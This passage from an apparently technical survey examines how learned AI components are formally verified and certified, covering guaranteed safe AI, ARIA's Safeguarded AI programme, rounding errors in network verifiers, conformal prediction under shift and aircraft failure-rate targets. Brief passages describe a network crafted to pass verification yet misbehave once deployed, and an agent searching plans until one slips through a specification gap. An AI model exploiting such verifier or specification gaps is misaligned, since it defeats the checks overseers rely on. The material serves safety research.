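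However, the proof covers only the pictures that the generative model can produce. If it never produces tyre marks or puddles, the proof doesn't cover a runway that has them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of learned models of the world, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that realistic images can hide errors in the underlying physics. For example, the markings on a convincing generated runway might be slightly too wide for the stated distance, and a proof based on that image would then be about the wrong geometry. Wang and colleagues also say that a model used for evaluation should be sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates. If a generative model and a detector are trained on the same photographs, the same rare situations may be missing from both.

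### Guaranteed Safe AI

Engineers may be able to specify what a self-driving car must do even if they can't specify what its detector must do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this point, and Bensalem and colleagues likewise recommend analysing the whole system before its learned components.

The system's requirement can be easier for the detector to meet than a requirement to be right in every frame. A car travelling at 20 m/s that needs 44 metres to stop has 1.8 seconds to detect a pedestrian who comes into view at 80 metres. At ten frames a second, the detector processes 18 frames in that time, and one correct detection is enough if the car brakes in response. But "the car never hits anyone" can't hold unconditionally, because somebody may step out a metre in front of it. The specification has to state which situations the requirement covers,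 and proving that the system meets it requires predicting what happens after the car acts.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose that safety-critical AI systems come with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. They call this approach "guaranteed safe AI" and grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the grades.

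| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges rely on their intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
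| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Strong guarantees require a verifier of at least grade 8, which can measure after a finite time how much remains unchecked. By these grades, Bak and Tran's work had a strong verifier and a hand-written specification of one limited property. Its world model is harder to grade. Dalrymple and colleagues expect hand-made models to reach grade 4 or 5, but Bak and Tran's model assumes that intruders never turn, so its grade should seemingly be lower.

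One proposal for self-driving cars is a "rulebook" that ranks its rules, so that avoiding a person could take priority over staying in lane. A backup system would have to satisfy a smaller set of core rules when the car is in a situation that the world model doesn't cover.

The proposal doesn't remove the specification gap, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length. They ask how anyone would formalise the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy may work well in ordinary conditions but fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

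Verification can make gaps in a specification more dangerous if an AI agent keeps proposing plans until one passes. Suppose the specification misses one dangerous plan in a thousand. This rarely matters if the agent submits a single plan that it chose for other reasons. But if it searches thousands of plans for the most profitable one that passes, and breaking a rule the specification omits is profitable, it is likely to find a dangerous plan that the specification misses. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, partly to reduce the incentive to keep searching. An agent that has met a limit on harm gains nothing by optimising further, whereas one that maximises a score always does.

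### Whether models of the world can be accurate enough

In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects to the world model more than to the specification. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, engineers could hardly collect accurate enough data about starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that the function of about 40% of RNA is unknown and describes the required knowledge as a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

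Proposals for safe DNA synthesis show how much depends on the choice of specification. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI system that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a limit. Its world model would have to describe how molecules cause disease, and the critics say nobody has that kind of knowledge. Another example is a machine that provably can't synthesise certain pathogens. If engineers specify those pathogens as a list of sequences, the machine only has to compare sequences reliably, which requires almost no biology. But it would also make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

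Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection in three ways. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this figure is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second reaches 1,000 steps in 100 seconds. To keep the figure at 99% for that many steps, ε must be about 0.001%. The formula therefore supports guarantees for short periods, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again.

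They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system would need one to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably. This is less convincing, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right about the few things the plan depends on, while a safety proof needs a model that covers everything that could go wrong. The AI system's model may also be impossible for people to inspect. Nor does the argument apply to the ACAS Xu networks, which cause collisions without planning anything.

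Their remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right. Bak and Tran's assumption that intruders fly straight is easier to find and criticise than the assumptions behind a set of test photographs, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

The advocates' best argument is that engineers rarely need an exact model, only a conservative one that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. Bridge builders, for example, design for a load heavier than any they expect, so they don't need to predict the path of every lorry. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory helped reduce the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

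Conservative models work less well for human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving the system safe for all of them. If a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 m/s, the set after two seconds is a disc with a radius of 6 metres. A car that had to avoid the whole disc would slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. In the earlier conformal prediction example, a radius of 0.8 metres around the predicted position was enough for 90% coverage. The larger disc gives a much stronger guarantee, but may make the car unusable. A conservative model is therefore enough when the worst case isn't much worse than the normal one, as with a bridge or a generator's output limits.

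### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme originally directed by Dalrymple that aims to make this approach work. The first plan, published in early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to persuade people that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In April 2025 the programme funded nine teams, two led by Oxford researchers, to develop quantitative guarantees for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

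In late 2025, ARIA stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders explained that they would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because they expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the same abilities soon. ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, but let existing projects finish.

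In a May 2026 thesis, the programme's new director says the plan changed because AI has advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write models and proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, according to the programme's page (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The programme is due to end in late 2027.

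The thesis still lists energy grids, aircraft and medical devices as later targets, and neither reason for the change implies that physical systems are too hard to model. But the change postpones the test that matters most to the critics. An accurate world model is easiest to write for software, because much of a program's environment is other programs with exact rules. Success there would be little evidence that pedestrians or cells can be modeled accurately.

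In one of the earlier projects, a team studying pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models before proving anything. Physical and social domains require this kind of work, and better proof tools don't remove it. Ammann acknowledges that when AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

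### When the world model is learned

If nobody can write the world model by hand, engineers can train one on data. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be necessary for very complex environments. But a learned world model is hard to verify for the same reasons as the learned component it was meant to help verify.

High average accuracy isn't enough to make such a model safe to rely on. Wang and colleagues point out that small errors can accumulate over a long prediction, and that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a planner compares 100 routes, each with a true collision risk of 5%. The model's estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The planner will choose the route whose risk the model underestimates most, typically one with an estimated risk of about 1.2%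 instead of 5%.

The training goal can also remove information that safety requires. Some world models learn to predict only what affects a reward. If people seldom delayed a warehouse robot during training, and the robot was rewarded for fast deliveries, its model might omit where people are standing. Other models represent objects and their positions explicitly, which makes it easier to check whether a path is clear. However, Wang and colleagues note that these models depend on detecting and tracking the objects, so a proof about a car that uses such a model still depends on the obstacle detector.

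*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes learning the world model and verifying the agent together. The system would keep measuring how far the model's predictions are from reality and accept a proof only where the model has been reliable. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data don't include the forklifts that use it. A verifier that relied on the model alone would approve the route, but the proposed verifier would mark it as uncertified because the robot has too little data from there.

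This is a research proposal, not a working system. Delgrange says current estimates of a model's error are conservative and usually assume the data don't change, although a learning agent keeps visiting new places. A related method keeps every world model that fits the data and accepts a change in behaviour only if all of them predict an improvement. It can guarantee that the agent doesn't get worse, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't yet scale to large problems.

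Constraints can narrow the range of possible errors. For example, a world model for a warehouse could have a final layer that rules out predictions in which objects pass through walls or move faster than their motors allow. Calibration must then cover what the constraints leave open, such as how often a forklift comes round the corner. The ε in the formula for model error must come from reference data on such events, so the final guarantee is statistical even if the proof about the model is exact.

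The regress need not continue forever, because the world model may be simpler than the component it helps to verify. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. The laws of motion for a car are likewise simpler than a network that drives it. This argument is weakest when the world model has to predict people, whose behaviour may be harder to describe than the driving network.

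### Evidence that would settle the question

Accident investigations could show how large the specification gap is in practice. For each accident involving a verified component, investigators would need to establish whether the verified property held and whether the world model's assumptions were true. If both held and someone was still hurt, the specification had missed part of safety. If an assumption was false, the accident would support the critics' case about world models. If the assumptions were true but the property failed, the fault would lie in the proof or the implementation, and the accident would give little support to either side.

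Some evidence of this kind exists for ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs evidently took for granted. Ammann, however, describes a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. One of these components was seL4, a small operating-system core written by engineers.

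Neither case shows how well a specification works for a learned component. A more useful case would be a learned collision-avoidance system with a closed-loop proof and several years of recorded flights. Engineers could then compare every close encounter with the proof's assumptions about sensors, pilots and how intruder aircraft fly.

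## Do the guarantees hold after deployment?

A closed-loop proof for a learned collision-avoidance system may not hold on the aircraft, even if the proved property captures safety. The proof is about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the program on the aircraft rounds after nearly every operation. A calibrated component has a similar problem, because engineers measured its errors on data from before deployment and conditions may have changed since.

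Researchers disagree about whether ignoring rounding undermines a verifier's guarantee or is a detail that engineers can fix. Jia and Rinard argue in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or malicious networks. Murray found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) that a certifier that ignores rounding was sound in practice for three ordinary networks.

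### The order of additions

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵) it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives a number halfway between two that the format can store, and the usual rounding rule returns 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on its order:

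(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In single precision, which many neural networks use, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors split this sum into parts and combine the results in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the system processes at once. So the same weights and input can give slightly different outputs on two computers, and sometimes in two runs on one computer.

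*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network could produce.

For example, suppose a verifier computes an interval for the sum above in the order (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Every step is exact, so the verifier reports the interval [1, 1], which means the output is at least 1. This is true in exact arithmetic, but a computer that evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ instead outputs 0. If the verifier had used that order and rounded outwards at each step, it would have found [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] after the addition and [0, 2] after the subtraction, which contains both 0 and 1.

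Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier performs additions in the same order as the deployed system. If engineers don't know that order, or it varies between runs, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it, and they conjecture that the problem is NP-hard. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the result still applies to the ideal network rather than the deployed one.

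Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and none was practically sound. Someone who controls a network's weights can exploit this to make a network that passes verification but misbehaves once deployed. Some of the tools caught some of the faulty networks, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since nothing in the tools' methods guarantees it.

### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

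That result should worry anyone who verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust. For a company that trained its own network, the concern is whether ordinary rounding could invalidate a proof by accident.

Murray investigated this with a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose own code has been formally verified. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin (the difference between the winning score and a rival's score) can change as the input moves. The certifier guarantees that the label stays the same within a distance ε if, for every rival label,

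margin > L × ε

For three networks that classify small images, Murray found pairs of inputs that broke such guarantees, but only at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Researchers normally use distances between 0.141 and 0.3 for these networks. At those distances, a search found no ordinary image that refuted any test image's certificate. Rounding errors were tiny, and most certificates had slack. The search could have missed such an image, so the result is good evidence about these three networks but not a proof.

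The slack depends on the number format. When Murray ran the same networks in half precision, the distances rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger. Engineers who compress a network to fit a small device may therefore use up slack they had unknowingly relied on.

A complete verifier leaves less margin for error, because it can certify a network as robust right up to the true limit. Jia and Rinard exploited this by adjusting the brightness of images until the proof only just held. They then found small changes that altered the label in practice, although the verifier had ruled such changes out and nobody had tampered with the networks. An honest developer faces this danger mostly in such borderline cases, and can avoid them by proving a slightly stricter property than required. But this is a guarantee only if the extra margin exceeds a proven limit on the rounding error.

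### Proofs that account for arithmetic

Murray's remedy is to compute such a limit. A larger Lipschitz constant can't do the job, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The new check adds a separate term instead. In outline, it is

margin > L × ε + allowance for rounding

The allowance has to cover every input within distance ε of the one being certified. It also requires a proof that no number in the calculation grows too large for the format to store.

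The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted, and took milliseconds per input. It lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny colour photographs, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. Allowances for rounding can easily be too cautious. At single precision, the rival tool ERAN lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because of its own allowance. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is unverified and covers only simple layered networks.

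Another solution is to control the computer that runs the network. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will need strong assumptions about deployment, such as a known and fixed order of operations. These assumptions seem realistic for a collision-advisory network with 300 units on a dedicated avionics computer, but are much less realistic for a large model on shared graphics processors. The verifiers themselves have a similar problem, because much of their speed comes from graphics processors. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim floating-point soundness for it on ordinary processors, but it ran on a machine with a graphics processor in the 2026 competition.

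Fixed-point networks avoid the problem of the order of addition. They store every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 0.001. Sums of whole numbers are exact unless they overflow, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is always 1 if the format has room for it. Products still need rounding, but engineers can specify the rounding exactly or bound its error. For this reason, Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which use such coarse numbers. Converting a network to fixed point changes it, so engineers have to verify the converted version, which may be less accurate than the original.

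### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs of its own. Ladner and colleagues counted the answers in the main track of the 2026 competition that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Answers credited | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
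| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools had no penalties. Penalties in the table include both invalid counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, and false proofs, which could put an unsafe component into service. Agate's 955 are probably mostly invalid counterexamples, since its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted them and the competition credited the tool with no valid ones. The other high counts come mostly from the benchmark of questions put to chatbots, which accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties and 54 of nnenum's 58. This suggests that each tool had one recurring fault and was not unreliable in general.

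A low count of detected false proofs doesn't establish soundness, because the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and may report a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but the competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

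Agreement between tools can also be misleading. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute bounds with the same library, so a bug in it could make both wrong in the same way. And if no one can find a violation in a benchmark, false proofs go unnoticed. For example, no tool contradicted ACT's proofs about small vision transformers, but ACT's ten penalties elsewhere are a reason to treat those proofs with caution.

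SoundnessBench, the benchmark with failures hidden from gradient search, addresses this because its designers planted the counterexamples and know where they are. A tool that claims to have proved a property that has one is certainly wrong, even if no other tool finds the violation. In the main track, α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, even though its own team had designed it. NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties there. The organisers have not yet used known answers to score the tools but plan to explore doing so.

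Later competitions changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier ones accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, one tool might prove that the output stays below 1.5 for every allowed input, while another submitted an input slightly outside the allowed range that produced an output of 1.5 or more.

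Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie exactly within the allowed range. The organisers run it through a fixed version of a reference program. If the output is 1.5 or more, the counterexample is valid and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If the output is below 1.5 but within the tolerance of 0.0001, such as 1.49995, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the result can't be used against a claimed proof. Any lower output counts as an error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might get a different verdict on another computer.

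No such simple check exists for a claimed proof. The verifier can instead write out its reasoning in a form that a separate program can check. For the earlier network with two units, whose output is at most 1, the record could consist of a straight-line bound for each unit and the sum of those bounds. A checker would confirm these steps without needing a record of how the verifier found them. For a branch-and-bound proof, it would check the bound in each region and check that the regions together cover every allowed input. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker, which can be far smaller than the verifier. They could accept proofs from Vibecheck without reading its code, which an AI agent wrote.

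Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal of the competition. Checked proofs would guard against bugs in the verifier, but they would still apply to an ideal network that uses exact arithmetic unless the checker's rules also accounted for rounding.

### When conditions change

Better software can remove bugs and rounding problems. It can't stop the world from changing after engineers have collected their reference data.

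The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which makes the error on a new case equally likely to fall at any rank among the reference errors. The delivery robot, for example, surrounds each predicted position with a disc of radius 0.8 metres. If its prediction errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.89 metres, the disc contains the pedestrian 90% of the time. If the robot then moves to a busier street where every error is 50% larger, errors range up to 1.33 metres and coverage falls to 60%. The guarantee no longer applies because new errors now tend to rank near the top. Ordinary conformal prediction gives no warning of this, and the robot keeps using the same disc.

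Coverage can fall even if the component works as well as before in every condition. In winter, for example, more of the cases may occur at night, when the component's prediction sets miss the truth more often.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a change in the mix of operating conditions. If the reference data contain 80% day cases and 20% night cases but deployment will be half day and half night, each day case gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625 and each night case a weight of 50/20 = 2.5. The threshold is then the error below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small correction for the new case. This works only if engineers know the new proportions and errors at night are still distributed as they were in the reference data. It also requires some reference data from every condition, because weighting cannot show how the component performs in snow if the data contain no snow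 cases.

Adaptive methods don't need to know anything about the shift in advance. They adjust the error rate a that the method aims for after each prediction:

new a = old a + γ × (target − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the set failed to contain the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises a by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten is a miss. a can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the sets include everything when a is below 0 and are empty when it is above 1. The share of misses over 10,000 predictions must therefore be within about one percentage point of 10%, however the data change.

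The method does need the true outcome soon after each prediction. A robot can see where the pedestrian went two seconds later, but nobody labels an obstacle detector's images on the road. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, also object that an average over time doesn't ensure safety at any particular moment. After a long easy period, the sets may be so small that a sudden change causes more than 100 consecutive misses before they grow large enough again. At ten predictions a second, the robot would be wrong about the pedestrian for over ten seconds.

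Robust conformal prediction makes the sets larger in advance. Engineers assume that the new distribution of errors is within some distance r of the old one. In one version, r is the most any error can grow, and the threshold increases by r. On the busier street, errors grow by at most 0.44 metres. Adding this to the disc's radius gives 1.24 metres and 93% coverage, which is more than enough. If the engineers had guessed 0.2 metres, coverage would have been only 75%. Other versions measure the shift differently. For example, if the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, 95% sets still have at least 90% coverage.

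The guarantee is only as reliable as the value of r, and Rahaman and colleagues concede that nobody can know this value without prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few recordings made in the new conditions, or treating it as a safety margin and tuning it by experience.

### A planner tested under ten shifts

Rahaman and colleagues tried to keep the margin small by measuring conditions during operation. Their simulated vehicle drove along a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one of which came towards it in its own lane. They created ten environments in which the obstacles drifted further and further sideways, and trained a generative model on five of them to produce typical prediction errors for a given average sideways speed. In use, the vehicle measured that speed, generated artificial errors to match it, and computed a threshold from them, adding an extra margin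 for inaccuracy in the generative model.

Both versions of the robust method reached the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, with almost no collisions. A planner that used a fixed threshold from the original conditions often violated the safety limit when it planned the whole trip in advance. Using artificial errors without the extra margin also led to violations, so the margin was necessary even though the model had been trained on similar environments. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even when coverage was poor.

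The study shows that engineers can handle a shift if they know what is changing and can measure it. Four of the five environments that the generative model hadn't seen lay between environments it had seen. If the obstacles had started to brake suddenly, their sideways speed might not have revealed the change. The safety theorem also assumes that the planner can always find a plan that avoids the enlarged sets, which gets harder as the margin grows. A planning step, including the time to generate the artificial errors, took less than half a second. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle's time step was only an eighth of a second.

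### When the planner causes the shift

The system itself causes some shifts, since pedestrians and other vehicles react to a new planner. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, consider a robot whose reference data come from a controller that ignores prediction errors. Once conformal prediction adds a safety margin, the robot keeps further away from others, and their reactions make the data used to set the margin out of date.

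Their solution is to repeat the calibration:

1. Record interactions under the current controller.
2. Compute a new safety margin from the prediction errors.
3. Run the controller with that margin and record again.
4. Stop when the margin no longer changes.

At that point, the data match the behaviour of the controller that produced them, and the coverage guarantee applies again.

The procedure is certain to settle if each change in the data leads to a smaller change in the next round. Binny and Dixit express this with two constants. One limits how much the margin can change in response to the data, and the other limits how much the data can change in response to the margin. The guarantee requires their product to be less than 1. If it is 0.5, a change of 0.4 metres in the margin leads to a change of at most 0.2 metres in the next round and at most 0.1 metres in the one after. If the product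 is above 1, the margin may keep swinging back and forth.

The condition is plausible when everyone adjusts smoothly, but less so when a slightly larger margin makes the robot pass a pedestrian on the left instead of the right, because the pedestrian's path may then change completely. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. Repeating the method on a real street would be riskier, since the robot has to collect the data while driving with margins that aren't yet valid.

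A delivery robot in a new city would face both reactions to the robot and changes from outside at once, but each of the two planning studies handles only one of these. Binny and Dixit handle reactions to the robot, while Rahaman and colleagues handle outside changes and leave such reactions to future work.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Engineers often respond to a shift by retraining the component on newer data. This may improve its performance, but a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones.

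Repeating the proof takes little time for small networks. Under the 2026 competition's time limits, repeating its ACAS Xu questions on a retrained set of networks would take at most six hours. For larger networks, engineers may be able to reuse part of the old proof. Suppose the limit on a network's output is 1.5, and a verifier showed that the old network's output never exceeds 1. If the new network's output differs by at most 0.3 for every allowed input, it can't exceed 1.3, so the property still holds. Engineers can state such a comparison directly in the specification format introduced for the 2026 competition, which can describe properties that involve several networks. Ladner and colleagues also list NNV, a tool whose latest version analyses networks with slightly altered weights. A proof that covers a range of weights would remain valid for any update within that range.

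Some updates can affect the guarantees without changing the weights. A new processor, a different software library or a conversion to lower precision can change the rounding, so proofs that depend on the order of operations need checking again. A new camera leaves the proof intact but may make the reference data obsolete.

Calibration has to be repeated after retraining, because the old thresholds were calculated from the old network's errors. If the reference data are still representative, engineers only have to run the new network on them and sort its errors to set new thresholds. But developers tend to retrain on cases the component got wrong, and any cases they take from the reference set can no longer serve as reference data. A component that is updated regularly therefore needs a steady supply of new reference cases.

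A language-model agent is harder to update safely. Nobody can currently bound how far a retrained agent's behaviour differs from the old one's over all possible conversations, so its earlier test record gives only indirect evidence about the new version. A constraint layer or a verified monitor with a fallback can keep its guarantee after an update, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the component's weights. Engineers still have to check that the update hasn't changed anything the monitor relies on, such as the detector that supplies its distances.

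## Does the evidence reach the failure rates that certifiers require?

A guarantee that holds in deployment can still be too weak for certification. For large airliners, aviation authorities require any failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Learned components have recorded far higher failure rates. For example, the avoidance planner that Boeing flew in 2021 failed in 2% of simulated conflicts.

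Researchers have argued for decades over whether evidence about components can support such a low rate for a whole system. Sceptics hold that nobody can test for long enough, and that multiplying the failure rates of the parts assumes that the parts fail independently, which nobody can demonstrate. Others reply that engineers can go further than testing alone allows by adding proofs, prior knowledge, simulation and redundant parts.

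### Failure-free testing

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails each trial independently with a small probability p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is about e^(−pn). When a system completes n trials without a failure, engineers can rule out any value of p for which this chance is below 5%, with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so p is at most about 3/n. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails at most about 1% of the time.

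The same rule works for hours of operation. The table applies it to the rates that authorities allow for three classes of failure in large aircraft.

| Severity of the failure | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

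A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to accumulate the required 3 billion failure-free hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours.

Cars need less evidence, because human drivers are a less demanding standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it matches this rate, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. A commercial fleet of 5,000 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would take about one year, but the public would bear the risk while the company collected the evidence.

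This test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

Testing an obstacle detector on its own is much faster, but it doesn't measure how often the car will crash, because most single-frame mistakes do no harm. To turn the detector's error rate into a crash rate, engineers need to know how the rest of the car responds to each kind of mistake. The National Academies find major gaps in the science and practice of testing such systems, and note that machine-learning researchers mostly evaluate components, usually for accuracy alone.

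### The case against ultra-low rates

Two papers from 1993 made the sceptical argument about ordinary software. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli pointed out that the required tests would take impractically long. They added that building several versions of a program doesn't solve the problem, because the versions must fail independently, and an experiment to confirm this would take about as long as testing the whole system.

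Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system except that it has run for T hours without failing, and they treated every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

T ÷ (T + t)

After 10,000 hours without failure, a system has a 99.9% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only a 50% chance of lasting another 10,000 hours. Its expected failure rate after T failure-free hours is 1/T per hour, so reaching a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proofs, good engineering practice and experience with similar systems add confidence, but doubted that anyone could show they add enough.

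Both arguments apply to learned components, since neither depends on how the software was made. The problem is arguably worse for learned components because engineers have less of the other evidence to add.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The formula T ÷ (T + t) assumes almost no prior knowledge, but engineers usually have some. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use one modest piece of it without having to specify a full prior distribution.

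Suppose that proofs and reviews have made engineers 90% sure that a component has no fault that could cause the failure in question. They don't know how high the failure rate might be in the other 10% of cases, so the method assumes whatever makes the answer worst. After T clean hours, the worst possibility is a rate of about 1/T. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would seldom cause a failure afterwards. If c is the initial confidence that no fault exists, this gives

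expected failure rate ≤ (1 − c)/c × 1/(2.718 × T)

With c = 90%, the limit after T failure-free hours is about 0.041/T, so reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 41 million failure-free hours instead of a billion. With c = 99%, it takes 3.7 million, which 420 aircraft flying non-stop could complete in a year. The chance of a failure in the next T hours also falls, from 50% to less than 3% at c = 90%.

Most of the gain comes from c, so someone has to justify its value. For a collision-advisory network with a proof of the relevant property, a c of 90% may even be too low, as long as the property is the right one and the proof accounts for rounding. For a camera-based obstacle detector, the assumption that no fault exists is false, because every such detector makes some errors. Engineers can replace "has no fault" with "fails less than once in 10¹⁰ hours", but then they need grounds for believing a stronger claim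 than the one they set out to show. The method also requires test conditions that represent actual use, and a single failure during the test disproves the no-fault hypothesis and removes the whole advantage.

### Rare-event simulation

Simulation can create dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. The usual technique, importance sampling, then corrects for the exaggeration by giving each simulated run a weight:

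weight = probability of the scene in reality ÷ probability of the scene in the simulation

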